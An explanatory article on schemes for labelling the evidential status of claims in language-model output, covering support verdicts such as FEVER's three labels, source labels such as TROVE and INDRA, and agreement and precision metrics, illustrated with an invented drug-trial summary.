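# Labelling the evidential status of claims in the output of language models

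## What is the evidential status of a claim?

The evidential status of a claim is how it relates to the evidence for it. A claim here is a statement that a reader can assess on its own, usually a sentence or part of one. Large language models are computer programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. Their output tends to sound equally sure throughout, even though one sentence may repeat a document that the user supplied and the next may be a calculation from that document or a guess. Researchers have therefore proposed schemes that label the evidential status of each claim.

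Much of a model's output draws on parametric knowledge, which is what the model retains from training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many systems also use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Readers can check a claim against a retrieved document, but they usually have nothing to check a claim against when it comes from parametric knowledge, which doesn't include a record of which training documents a fact came from.

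An invented example shows the difficulty. A model receives the report of a drug trial. According to the report, 240 patients enrolled, and blood pressure fell by 9 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) on the drug and by 2 mmHg on placebo, an inactive pill. The report contains nothing about strokes or about how the drug works. The model's summary makes four claims:

- (a) 240 patients enrolled.
- (b) The drug lowered blood pressure by 7 mmHg more than placebo.
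- (c) It works by widening small arteries.
- (d) No patient had a stroke.

Claim (a) repeats the report, and (b) follows from it by subtraction. Claim (c) must come from somewhere else, most likely from parametric knowledge, since many blood-pressure drugs widen small arteries. Claim (d) has no evidence to support it. The investigators may have seen no strokes, or may have seen some and not reported them. The wording of the four sentences does not show these differences.

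### Truth, confidence, assertiveness and evidence

The evidential status of a claim is its relation to some body of evidence. This is distinct from the claim's truth, which depends on how things are in the world, the model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the claim, and assertiveness, which is how sure the wording sounds to a reader. People confuse the four because they often vary together, but any of them can change while the others stay the same.

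A well-supported claim can be false, and an unsupported one can be true. Suppose that a typist turned 204 into 240 when preparing the trial report. Claim (a) would then be false despite having perfect support. Claim (c) may well be true, even though the report gives no reason to believe it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define attribution separately from truth. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". A reader can affirm "According to the trial report, 240 patients enrolled" without any view on how many really did. They leave the source's trustworthiness to separate measures.

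Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, scored correctness and support separately. He gave an open model, Qwen3-32B, small tables in which one decisive entry was missing. Bronder told the model that missing meant unknown, and it could fetch the entry with a single tool call. In 21 of 64 cases it gave a definite answer without the evidence. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by luck, so the model scored 54 out of 64 for correctness but only 43 out of 64 for support. The split is nearly even because Bronder paired each table with two hidden completions, one that made the answer right and one that made it wrong, so it doesn't show how often lucky guesses happen in ordinary use. In a second test with 512 responses, another model, Gemma 4, never answered without checking. The Qwen3-32B result does show that a count of wrong answers can miss half of the unsupported ones.

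Confidence is harder to define because researchers measure it in several ways: from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from how often it repeats an answer when asked again, or from the number it gives when asked how confident it is. They usually want the model to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of claims, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that it may be of little use for judging a single claim. A model that gave 60% confidence to every answer and got 60% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be no help in finding the errors. Finding them requires discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure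 is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, it was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They then simulated a model with a value of 0.71, which had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

The preprint *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports worse values, between 0.28 and 0.36, for four families of open models, which means that the models claimed more confidence for their fabrications than for their correct answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found a model's stated confidence useful, and about as good as methods that need more computation. It warned about repeated sampling, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. These differences suggest that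 the usefulness of a confidence figure depends a good deal on the model and the questions.

Even a confidence figure that closely tracked the truth would not identify the evidence for a claim. A model might be rightly sure of claim (c), and the reader would still not learn that the trial report does not address it. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, link confidence to evidence about as closely as is probably possible. They require the figure to change whenever a change in the available evidence makes a correct answer more or less likely. In their own tests on clinical diagnosis and on questions that need several facts, training models to do this cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, by up to 60%. But the output is still one number, and a reader cannot tell from it which document to open.

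Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, distinguish a model's confidence in a recommendation from the recommendation's warrant, which is the extent to which it holds up across reasonable variations of the situation. They estimate warrant by asking the model again, reordering the options, and then narrowing or widening the context. Two models were 100% confident about whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, but their choice failed the tests of repetition and rewording. Another model was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its choice passed every test. Stability is not evidence in the sense that documents or records are, and Vardi and Sedoc themselves note that a model that never changed its answers could earn the top category for everything.

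Readers mostly see a claim's wording, not the model's confidence or the evidence. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how closely the wording matches a model's "internal certainty". GPT-4 judged political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, explained each judgement and attached an uncertainty score. A second model, which the researchers had trained on human ratings, scored how assertive each explanation sounded. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a follow-up survey, 467 Americans rated explanations, and the correlation between certainty and the second model's assertiveness score was about 0.05. The 0.3 is the fairer figure, because the researchers had deliberately rewritten the survey explanations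 to sound more or less assertive, which would weaken any link. "Internal" is also a generous term for the certainty score, which is a statistically corrected version of the number GPT-4 gave when asked.

Later work measures the same gap assertion by assertion. *MetaFaith* (2025) takes the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" as two assertions and gives each a score for decisiveness (how firmly the wording puts it) and for the model's confidence. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

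F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose decisiveness and confidence are both 1.0 for the first assertion, and 0.5 and 0.9 respectively for the birth year. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so F is 0.8. The model hedged more on the birth year than its confidence warranted. The formula doesn't include evidence, so a model with no documents could score a perfect 1.

### Three kinds of label

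Schemes for labelling evidential status use three kinds of label, and some schemes combine them. A support verdict records whether a given body of evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. A source label records where the claim came from, such as a quotation, a tool result, an inference or the model's training. The grammar of some languages similarly requires speakers to mark whether they saw an event or only heard of it. A strength grade places the evidence on an ordered scale, such as low to high.

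The labels for the trial summary might look like this if the trial report is the only evidence. The strength grades are illustrative, since each scheme has its own scale.

| Claim | Support verdict | Source label | Strength grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 240 patients enrolled | supported | restated from the report | high: a direct count |
| (b) 7 mmHg more than placebo | supported, if arithmetic is allowed | inference from two figures | moderate: a single trial |
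| (c) widens small arteries | not settled | the model's training | nothing to grade |
| (d) no strokes | not settled | guess | nothing to grade |

Claims (c) and (d) get the same verdict, so only the source label distinguishes the textbook fact from the invention. Claims (a) and (b) also get the same verdict, but (b) asserts more than a count, because "lowered" implies that the drug caused the difference. How far the trial justifies that causal claim depends on matters such as whether the investigators assigned patients to the two groups at random. A strength grade can express this doubt, which a verdict of "supported" leaves out.

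### What a scheme has to fix

A labelling scheme needs to specify what each label applies to. Suppose only one half of the sentence "The trial enrolled 240 patients, none of whom had a stroke" has support. A single label for the whole sentence will mislead about one of the halves. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a program for checking claims against sources, gives a similar example, in which the claim is that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source says 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The program finds the first part supported and the second unsupported, and the sentence as a whole fails. Splitting sentences can, however, produce fragments that lose their meaning. Rashkin and colleagues use the reply "he was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who he was and when. They have the annotator judge the full proposition that the reply conveys in its context,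 which is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out.

The scheme must also specify the reference evidence, meaning the documents, records or tool results against which it labels the claim. This choice can change the result considerably. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models that answer clinical questions and attach verbatim quotations to their claims. For one of them, Claude Opus 5, the attached quotations fully supported 37.1% of the claims. When another model searched everything that Claude Opus 5 had read for the missing support, the share rose to 85.1%, though the answers were the same. Some of the rise may reflect a lenient judge, but most of it presumably comes from the wider pool of evidence. The prompt in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) restricts the judging model to a prepared evidence sheet. The model may use the paragraph containing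 the claims to interpret them, but not as evidence.

Anyone labelling claims must also decide how much support is enough. The standard notion is textual entailment. One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is true. Claim (a) passes this test easily. Claim (b) requires a subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic, but they list a sum of film running times among their hard cases because the reader must also know which films belong to the series and assume that the times refer to the same editions. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) audited claims that a Claude Haiku model had drawn from stored records. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated 97.2% of them as fully or partially supported. The estimate for complete entailment, a stricter test, was 59.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.5% to 70.2%. Many of the partly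 supported claims had the central fact right but added a detail, often a date or a name, that the record did not establish.

Finally, in self-labelling, the model labels its own claims as it writes them or just afterwards. In external labelling, a person, another model or a program that did not write the text labels them. Bronder's labeller was a short program that tried every permitted value for the missing table entry and called the model's answer unsupported if different values led to different correct answers. It needed neither the hidden answer nor the model's self-assessment. Few real documents are tidy enough for this method, so most external labelling relies on people or other models.

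### Scoring the labels

Researchers usually test an automatic labeller by comparing its labels with human ones. Precision is the share of the claims it marks as supported that people also mark as supported. Recall is the share of the claims people mark as supported that the labeller also marks. If people mark ten claims as supported and the labeller marks six, five of which are among those ten, its precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and its recall is 5/10, or 0.50. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.63, and drops sharply if either is low. *ExpertQA* (2023) found high precision and low recall when it compared an entailment model with the judgements of subject experts. The model was usually right when it marked a claim as supported, but it missed much of the support that experts saw.

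Human labels are only a useful standard if people agree on them, and raw agreement flatters. Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa, the best-known agreement coefficient, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

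*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Both call 6 abnormal and 11 normal, and they differ on 3, so observed agreement is 17/20, or 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so by chance they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the traces. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret as disagreement: the two doctors disagree about 31% as often as chance would predict. With only 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00, which is a good reason to distrust a kappa from a small sample.

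Many papers describe kappa in words, using bands that Landis and Koch suggested: 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read scans, uses the bands but calls them arbitrary. Kappa can be near zero despite high raw agreement when almost every item gets the same label.

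For more than two annotators, researchers use variants of kappa, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which keep its general form but define chance agreement slightly differently. One unusual annotator can lower them considerably. In Vanbelle and colleagues' extended example with five obstetricians, average agreement between pairs is 73% and kappa is 0.45. The fifth doctor calls 60% of the traces abnormal, far more than most of the others do. Without that doctor, average agreement is 88% and kappa is 0.75.

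## How do schemes record whether evidence supports a claim?

These schemes compare each claim with reference evidence and label it according to whether the evidence supports it. For model-written text, they usually split the text into claims, reword each claim so that it makes sense alone, drop claims that can't be checked, find evidence, and then assign the labels. A choice at any of these steps can change the label.

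### Where the three verdicts come from

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 short claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often changing the meaning on purpose. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". To mark a claim as supported or refuted, they had to select the Wikipedia sentences that settled it and judge whether those sentences alone gave stronger reason to think it true or false. They chose "not enough information" when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one of the sources someone might check.

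The schemes count evidence as refuting a claim only if the two cannot both be true. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Similarly, an article that introduces someone as an actor does not refute the claim that he was a lawyer. Evidence that someone was born elsewhere does refute a claim about their birthplace, because a person has only one.

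*FEVER*'s three verdicts became standard, but "not enough information" has never had a fixed meaning. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) traces the verdicts through later collections of scientific, medical and other claims, and points out that the builders of each collection chose for themselves what evidence to pair with that label. Thorne and colleagues had no evidence sentences for such claims, so they trained models with either a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence from the page closest to the claim. Models trained with only the random sentences tended to mistake related but uninformative text for support or refutation. The trial report is that kind of text for claim (c) in the trial summary, that the drug widens small arteries, because it covers the right drug but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

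### Splitting the text into claims

Each *FEVER* claim was written to contain a single fact, but a sentence from a language model seldom does. Rashkin and colleagues' standard, "attributable to identified sources", gives one yes-or-no label to a model's whole answer or summary. Before seeing the source, annotators decide whether they understand the output, because the source could help them fill in what a vague answer left out. They then decide whether the source supports everything in the output. The label does not distinguish details missing from the source from details that contradict it. The answer that the New York subway opened "in late 1904" fails because the document gives only the year, while an answer that credits six basketball players with four awards each fails because, according to the document, four of the six won three.

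An all-or-nothing label wastes a good deal of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They considered a "partial support" label but thought it too subjective for annotators to agree on. Instead they split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and calculated factual precision:

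factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The trial report supports two of the four claims in the trial summary, (a) and (b), so the summary's factual precision is 2/4, or 0.50. The formula treats every claim as equally important, although a false statement that nobody had a stroke could do far more harm than a wrong enrolment figure. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same formula.

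The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text. Claim (b) could become two claims, that the drug lowered blood pressure and that the fall was 7 mmHg greater than on placebo. The same summary would then score 3/5, or 0.60. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields a claim about each state, but someone could go on to extract "California exists". Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, report that an earlier program extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House, including that it is a place. Trivial claims like this are easy to support, so they raise the score.

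Factual precision also favours short summaries, since one containing only claim (a) would score 1. Song and colleagues therefore combine precision and recall into an F1 score. They define recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the median number of claims in all the models' responses to that kind of task. If K is 4, the full trial summary has precision and recall of 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The one-claim summary has precision of 1 and recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this score, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

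### Making each claim understandable alone

A claim can get the wrong verdict if it loses its context when a text is split into separate claims. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. A program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A search then finds him opposing regulation of health care, and the claim is judged false, though nothing has contradicted the original sentence.

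One proposal is to judge missing context by whether adding it changes the verdict. A program writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence for both versions, and compares the verdicts. Context that leaves the verdict unchanged is usually unimportant. For example, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and secured Bush's presidency doesn't need to name the court, because only one fits. But matching verdicts can hide a mistake. A program might extract "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence calling Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, then reach the right verdict using a page about a different man, a John Miller who designs buildings.

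Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, labels a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and sets it aside if the context doesn't show which reading is correct, even when other parts of the sentence are clear and checkable. It puts any context it infers in square brackets so that readers can tell it from the original wording. In the trial summary, "It works by widening small arteries" needs the drug's name before anyone searches for evidence. Otherwise, a page about almost any blood-pressure drug could appear to support it.

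### Opinions, forecasts and other uncheckable claims

Min and colleagues tested their method on biographies, which kept out most opinions but not all. Of the 30 unsupported claims they examined from PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine, five were subjective. In one, the model took a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia and presented it as fact. It wrote that his achievements were heroic, which can't be checked, when it could have written that the journalist called them heroic, which can.

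Song and colleagues extract only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. They ignore advice, fiction and opinion. Their program found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in models' continuations of passages from non-fiction books, and 0.03 per sentence in stories. Claimify can also remove just the unverifiable part of a sentence. If the trial summary had called the 7 mmHg difference "a promising result", Claimify would keep the number and remove that phrase.

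Dropping opinions is sensible when the aim is to score a model, because a model shouldn't be penalised for using a metaphor. It works less well when the labels are for readers, who may assume that an unlabelled sentence has been checked. Rashkin and colleagues do label opinions, but as unsupported. The statement that Louis XIV "was a very good person" fails because the source document doesn't contain it, which puts an opinion in the same category as an invented date. *FEVER* gave its annotators a better option, a separate flag for claims too vague, personal or ambiguous for any public information to settle. They could choose "not enough information" for claims that other public sources might settle.

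People often want such claims checked. Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What do people want to fact-check?*, collected 2,473 statements that 457 people had submitted to a fact-checking program because they were unsure about them. A model classified 21.4% as unverifiable, a category that includes moral judgements and speculative predictions, compared with 3% of a sample from *FEVER*. No human annotators checked the classification, so the figures are rough, but the gap is wide. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that fact-checking tools tell users when evidence cannot resolve a claim. A forecast such as "regulators will approve the drug next year" needs a label like this because, although the trial report may make approval more or less likely, no document can settle it yet.

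### Finding the evidence

Song and colleagues use the claim itself as a Google query and give the judging model the titles and snippets of up to ten results. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models generate roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from parametric knowledge. They then searched for evidence using only the name of each article's subject, so that the article's wording could not influence the results. A search on the name alone may, however, miss a page about one detail of the subject's life.

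The choice of sources affects how many claims are labelled as supported. Saeed and Razniewski took claims from 1,000 of their articles on subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia pages, and checked them once against Wikipedia and once against selected websites other than Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims and the other websites supported 76.3%. The share of unsettled claims was 13.3% with Wikipedia and 23.0% with the other websites, while the share of refuted claims was nearly the same (0.8% and 0.7%).

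### Why silence is not refutation

A judge that finds nothing about a claim may call it false. Min and colleagues did something close to this when they sorted the 30 unsupported claims by type of error. They put seven under "page-level contradiction", often because Wikipedia left out something it would be expected to mention if it were true. One claim was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other. *FEVER*'s annotators instead followed the rule that a list of someone's films is not necessarily complete.

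*FEVER*'s rule is safer because sources often leave out true things. Silence is informative only when there is good reason to think the source is complete. If the trial report had a table of every serious medical event and the table contained no strokes, claim (d) would follow. The report has no such table, so its silence neither supports nor refutes the claim.

Saeed and Razniewski instruct their judging model, GPT-4.1-nano, to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with it, and as "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't address it. Their instructions include three examples. The claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted by evidence that gives the year as 1850, but evidence that mentions only the school's location and art programmes is insufficient. Evidence that doesn't mention the Bauhaus, a German design school,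 is also insufficient for judging a claim that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum.

Saeed and Razniewski say that a naive judge without this rule confuses "the evidence does not mention X" with "the evidence refutes X", which mechanically inflates the rate of false claims and blurs the difference between gaps in knowledge and errors of fact. This is their rationale for the rule, not an experimental result. They also added a program that changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts, so the instruction alone does not catch every case.

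Their formulas show how the inflation would work. They report two figures that are easy to confuse:

precision = supported / (supported + refuted)

true rate = supported / all claims

Their precision leaves out unsettled claims, while their true rate includes them and is the same measure as Min and colleagues' factual precision. In the trial summary, two of the four claims are supported and none is refuted, so precision is 2/(2 + 0), or 1, and the true rate is 2/4, or 0.50. A judge that treated missing evidence as refutation would mark (c) and (d) as refuted. This would lower precision to 0.50 and raise the share of false claims from zero to half, with no change to the summary or the report.

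In a random sample of articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unsettled. A scheme with only two labels would have combined the refuted and unsettled claims as "unsupported", about 32% of the total, and many readers would have taken that figure for an error rate.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the shortfall reflects poor coverage in the sources, not hallucination by the model. The verdicts can't establish this, because their precision of 97.1% applies only to claims that Wikipedia could settle, and the unsettled claims may contain a higher share of errors. Those claims are concentrated in articles on more obscure subjects, where Min and colleagues found that models scored worse, although that score also falls when Wikipedia lacks the relevant information.

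### Partial support, inference and conflict

Splitting does not remove every partly supported claim. Suppose a judge receives the unsplit claim "The trial enrolled 300 patients, none of whom had a stroke", but the trial report gives a figure of 240 and does not mention strokes. Under the instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the whole claim is refuted because one part is. If the claim gave the correct figure, the first half would have support and the second would still have none, so the verdict would be "not enough information". *ElementCheck* (2026) is less clear. The version with 300 patients fits its definition of "refute", because the report contradicts part of the claim, but also its definition of "not enough evidence", because part of the claim cannot be verified. The prompt contains no rule for choosing between them.

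A single verdict also doesn't show which part of a claim is wrong or unsupported. In *TriQua* (2026), the judge lists the parts that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators mark the incorrect words in refuted claims. These notes take little space and show a reader what to correct.

Some claims follow from the evidence only by inference, so a scheme needs a rule about what the judge may add. *FEVER*'s annotators could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world. Evidence that someone won five Academy Awards therefore supports the claim that they won three. Checking whether Colin Firth is a Gemini takes one sentence with his birthday and another with the dates of the star sign. Suppose that the trial report called the drug a calcium channel blocker. A pharmacologist would accept claim (c) because drugs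 of that type widen arteries. Under *FEVER*'s rule, the claim would stay unsettled until someone added a document containing that fact. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* similarly requires a citation for each step of an inference and forbids the judge to fill gaps from memory.

*AfrIFact* (2026), which covers fact-checking in African languages, shows how loose wording can undermine such a rule. Its prompt tells the judge to use only the document, but defines "support" as meaning that the claim "is accurate" and "refute" as covering any inaccurate claim. Under those definitions, a model that already knew how the drug worked could reasonably mark (c) as supported, even though the document does not cover it.

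Sources can also conflict. Min and colleagues assume that they don't, which is roughly true of Wikipedia biographies but not of Wikipedia as a whole. Thorne and colleagues found one page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd. If a trial registry gave the enrolment as 204 and the report gave 240, claim (a) would have both support and contradiction. *ElementCheck* puts such claims under "not enough evidence". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* has a fourth verdict, "conflicting", which it keeps separate from missing or partial evidence. The separate label seems worthwhile even if it is rarely needed, because it lets readers know that they have to weigh two existing sources rather than find a new one. Some conflicts are only apparent. For example, a figure for one year does not by itself refute a claim about another.

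Annotators who read the same evidence may also disagree, and the rule for combining their labels affects the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* lets "supported" or "refuted" override "not enough information", on the grounds that an annotator who chose either has produced evidence. Song and colleagues take a majority vote and treat the claim as inconclusive if there is no majority. If two annotators find nothing and a third finds a supporting passage, the override labels the claim supported and the vote labels it inconclusive.

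### Merging or separating the negative verdicts

Song and colleagues began with more than two verdicts when they asked annotators to compare 320 claims with search results. The annotators marked 176 claims as supported and 9 as contradicted. For 128 claims, at least part was neither supported nor contradicted, and for 7 the results conflicted. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged every verdict except "supported" into "unsupported" for their later experiments. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, also uses two labels, as does *EAVer* (2026). *EAVer* measures how often a checker marks an unsupported claim as supported, which is probably more dangerous than the opposite mistake.

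The table compares how several schemes label the same three situations.

| Scheme | Evidence contradicts the claim | Evidence is silent | Sources conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | refuted | not enough information | no separate label |
| Rashkin and colleagues | not fully attributable | not fully attributable | no separate label |
| Min and colleagues | not supported | not supported | assumed not to happen |
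| Song and colleagues, as scored | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Saeed and Razniewski | refuted | insufficient | no separate label |
| *ElementCheck* | refute | not enough evidence | not enough evidence |
| *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* | refuted | not enough information | conflicting |

Merging contradicted and unsettled claims under one label does little harm if the purpose is to rank models, or if an editor plans to delete every claim without support. A score based on nine contradicted claims would be too noisy to mean much anyway. Readers need the distinction because they have to correct a contradicted claim but may only need to look further into an unsettled one. Separate verdicts can still be merged later, but splitting a merged label requires repeating the check.

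Even the most detailed of these schemes has one verdict for (a) and (b) and another for (c) and (d). A reader needs to know where each claim came from to decide whether to redo the subtraction in (b), open a pharmacology textbook for (c) or write to the investigators about (d).

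## How do schemes record where a claim came from?

Some languages mark the source of a claim in their grammar, using what linguists call evidentials. In Turkish, *Ali geldi* means "Ali came" and usually implies that the speaker saw it happen. *Ali gelmiş* also means "Ali came", but indicates that the speaker either heard it from someone or worked it out, perhaps from seeing a coat in the hall. Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, has five sets of verb endings to distinguish what the speaker saw, perceived with another sense, worked out from traces, heard from someone else or merely assumes.

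English speakers can add "apparently" or "I'm told" to a claim, but the grammar doesn't require it. Anyone who wants source labels in a model's English therefore has to invent the categories and needs a way to check that the model uses them correctly.

### Tracing a sentence to its source

The task is simplest when the text is finished and all its source documents are to hand. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, turned this case into a test for models. For each sentence of the text, a model has to find the document sentences it came from and name its relation to each of them:

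- **Quotation:** the sentence copies all or part of the source sentence.
- **Compression:** it condenses or combines source sentences.
- **Inference:** it follows from source sentences that don't state it outright, or makes them more general or more specific.
- **Others:** it does something else, such as negating or contradicting the source.

Each relation label applies to a pair of sentences, one from the output and one from the source, so the same output sentence can quote one source sentence and compress two others. The residual class overlaps with support verdicts because it includes sentences that contradict their source, which many of the schemes in the previous section would label "refuted".

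Zhu and colleagues took their texts from existing collections of news summaries, meeting summaries, government reports and answers to questions, in English and Chinese. For each of 5,199 sentences, three search methods each proposed ten possible source sentences, and the researchers kept those that at least two methods had found. GPT-4o then picked the likely sources and suggested relations. Eight graduate students corrected its work and searched the documents for sources it had missed, which took about 510 hours, or six minutes a sentence. On the tenth of the data that more than one student labelled, agreement (kappa) was 0.60 to 0.74 for the choice of source sentences and 0.49 to 0.62 for the relation. The students all started from GPT-4o's suggestions, which may have raised their agreement.

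The definitions are inconsistent about paraphrase. The article counts it as compression, but the students' instructions count it as quotation, and so does the table that converts GPT-4o's more detailed labels into the final four. If a summary changed "240 patients enrolled" to "the study recruited 240 people", the label would depend on which definition the annotator had read.

This inconsistency probably affected the test scores. The prompt for the tested models described quotation as copying, perhaps with slight modifications, and did not mention paraphrase. When GPT-4o chose from retrieved sentences, it labelled 533 quotations as compression. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra context led it to overinterpret simple quotations. But some of the 533 may have been paraphrases, which the prompt's description of quotation did not clearly cover.

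The models did much better at finding sources than at naming relations. When choosing from retrieved sentences, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score of the 11 models, with an F1 of 0.65 for sources and 0.39 for relations. GPT-4o did best when the models had to read the whole documents, though it had also drafted the labels. Even with retrieval, GPT-4o labelled only 299 of 672 inference cases correctly and mislabelled 311 as compression. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But the scores use pass@5, which normally counts a success if any of five attempts is right, so a single attempt would probably have scored lower.

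A more basic limitation is that Zhu and colleagues did not collect the texts directly from models, and they say the data contain no hallucinations. *TROVE* therefore has no label for a sentence without a source, which is the case readers of model output most need to know about. Later researchers have still found its relations useful, and GenProve trains a model to produce them as it writes.

### Marking what goes beyond the documents

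*INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) presents a research tool that tags the sentences *TROVE* leaves out. The tool helps historians study records that tobacco, chemical and fossil fuel companies had to disclose in lawsuits. The historian selects the documents, up to about five scholarly books' worth, and Anthropic's model Claude answers questions about them with quotations and document numbers. Claude can't search the web or fetch more documents during the session, but it can still use knowledge from its training, and the tags are meant to show when it does.

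There are three tags, and a sentence can have more than one:

- **Domain knowledge** marks a claim that relies on what the model learned in training.
- **Interpretation** marks an inference that goes beyond a literal reading of the documents.
- **Perspective shift** marks a passage that the user asked for from a particular viewpoint, such as that of an oil executive or a coral reef.

During INDRA's early development, Claude cited a 1971 letter by its document number, although the letter was not among the documents the researcher had selected. The letter was real and the number was correct, and Claude had evidently memorised both from public material about tobacco lawsuits. It gave the reference the first tag, domain knowledge. Akselrad and Proctor consider this the right result, because models are more likely to misquote a document they remember than one they have been given. The tag is meant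 to send the historian to the letter itself, and doesn't imply that the letter is fake or irrelevant.

A sentence that comes straight from the documents gets no tag. This keeps the page readable, but if the model omits a tag, a guess will look as if it came from the documents. One tag may also have to cover a sentence whose parts differ in status. In a sample answer about the weedkiller glyphosate, INDRA wrote that an assessment by the World Health Organization's cancer agency "was not casual" and then quoted a description of how the agency had carried it out. The description is in the documents, but INDRA added the judgement that the assessment was not casual.

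INDRA also sorts analytical claims into three tiers by how the documents support them. Direct evidence is an exact quotation or explicit statement. Circumstantial evidence is a pattern across details such as dates, authors and distribution lists. If an executive is on the distribution list of a memo about cancer, the list is circumstantial evidence that she knew of the risk. The interpretive tier is for claims about what the evidence means. This tier overlaps with the interpretation tag, but the tag would presumably also apply to the claim about the executive, since no document states it.

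A historian cannot tell from the tags or the tiers whether a document is honest. Company lawyers knew by the 1970s that courts might see internal memos, and employees learned to write guardedly. In one session, INDRA concluded from Exxon's staff magazines that the company had treated climate as "an actively debated but taken-seriously physical phenomenon". Akselrad and Proctor regard this conclusion as naive, given what historians know about Exxon's campaign against climate science.

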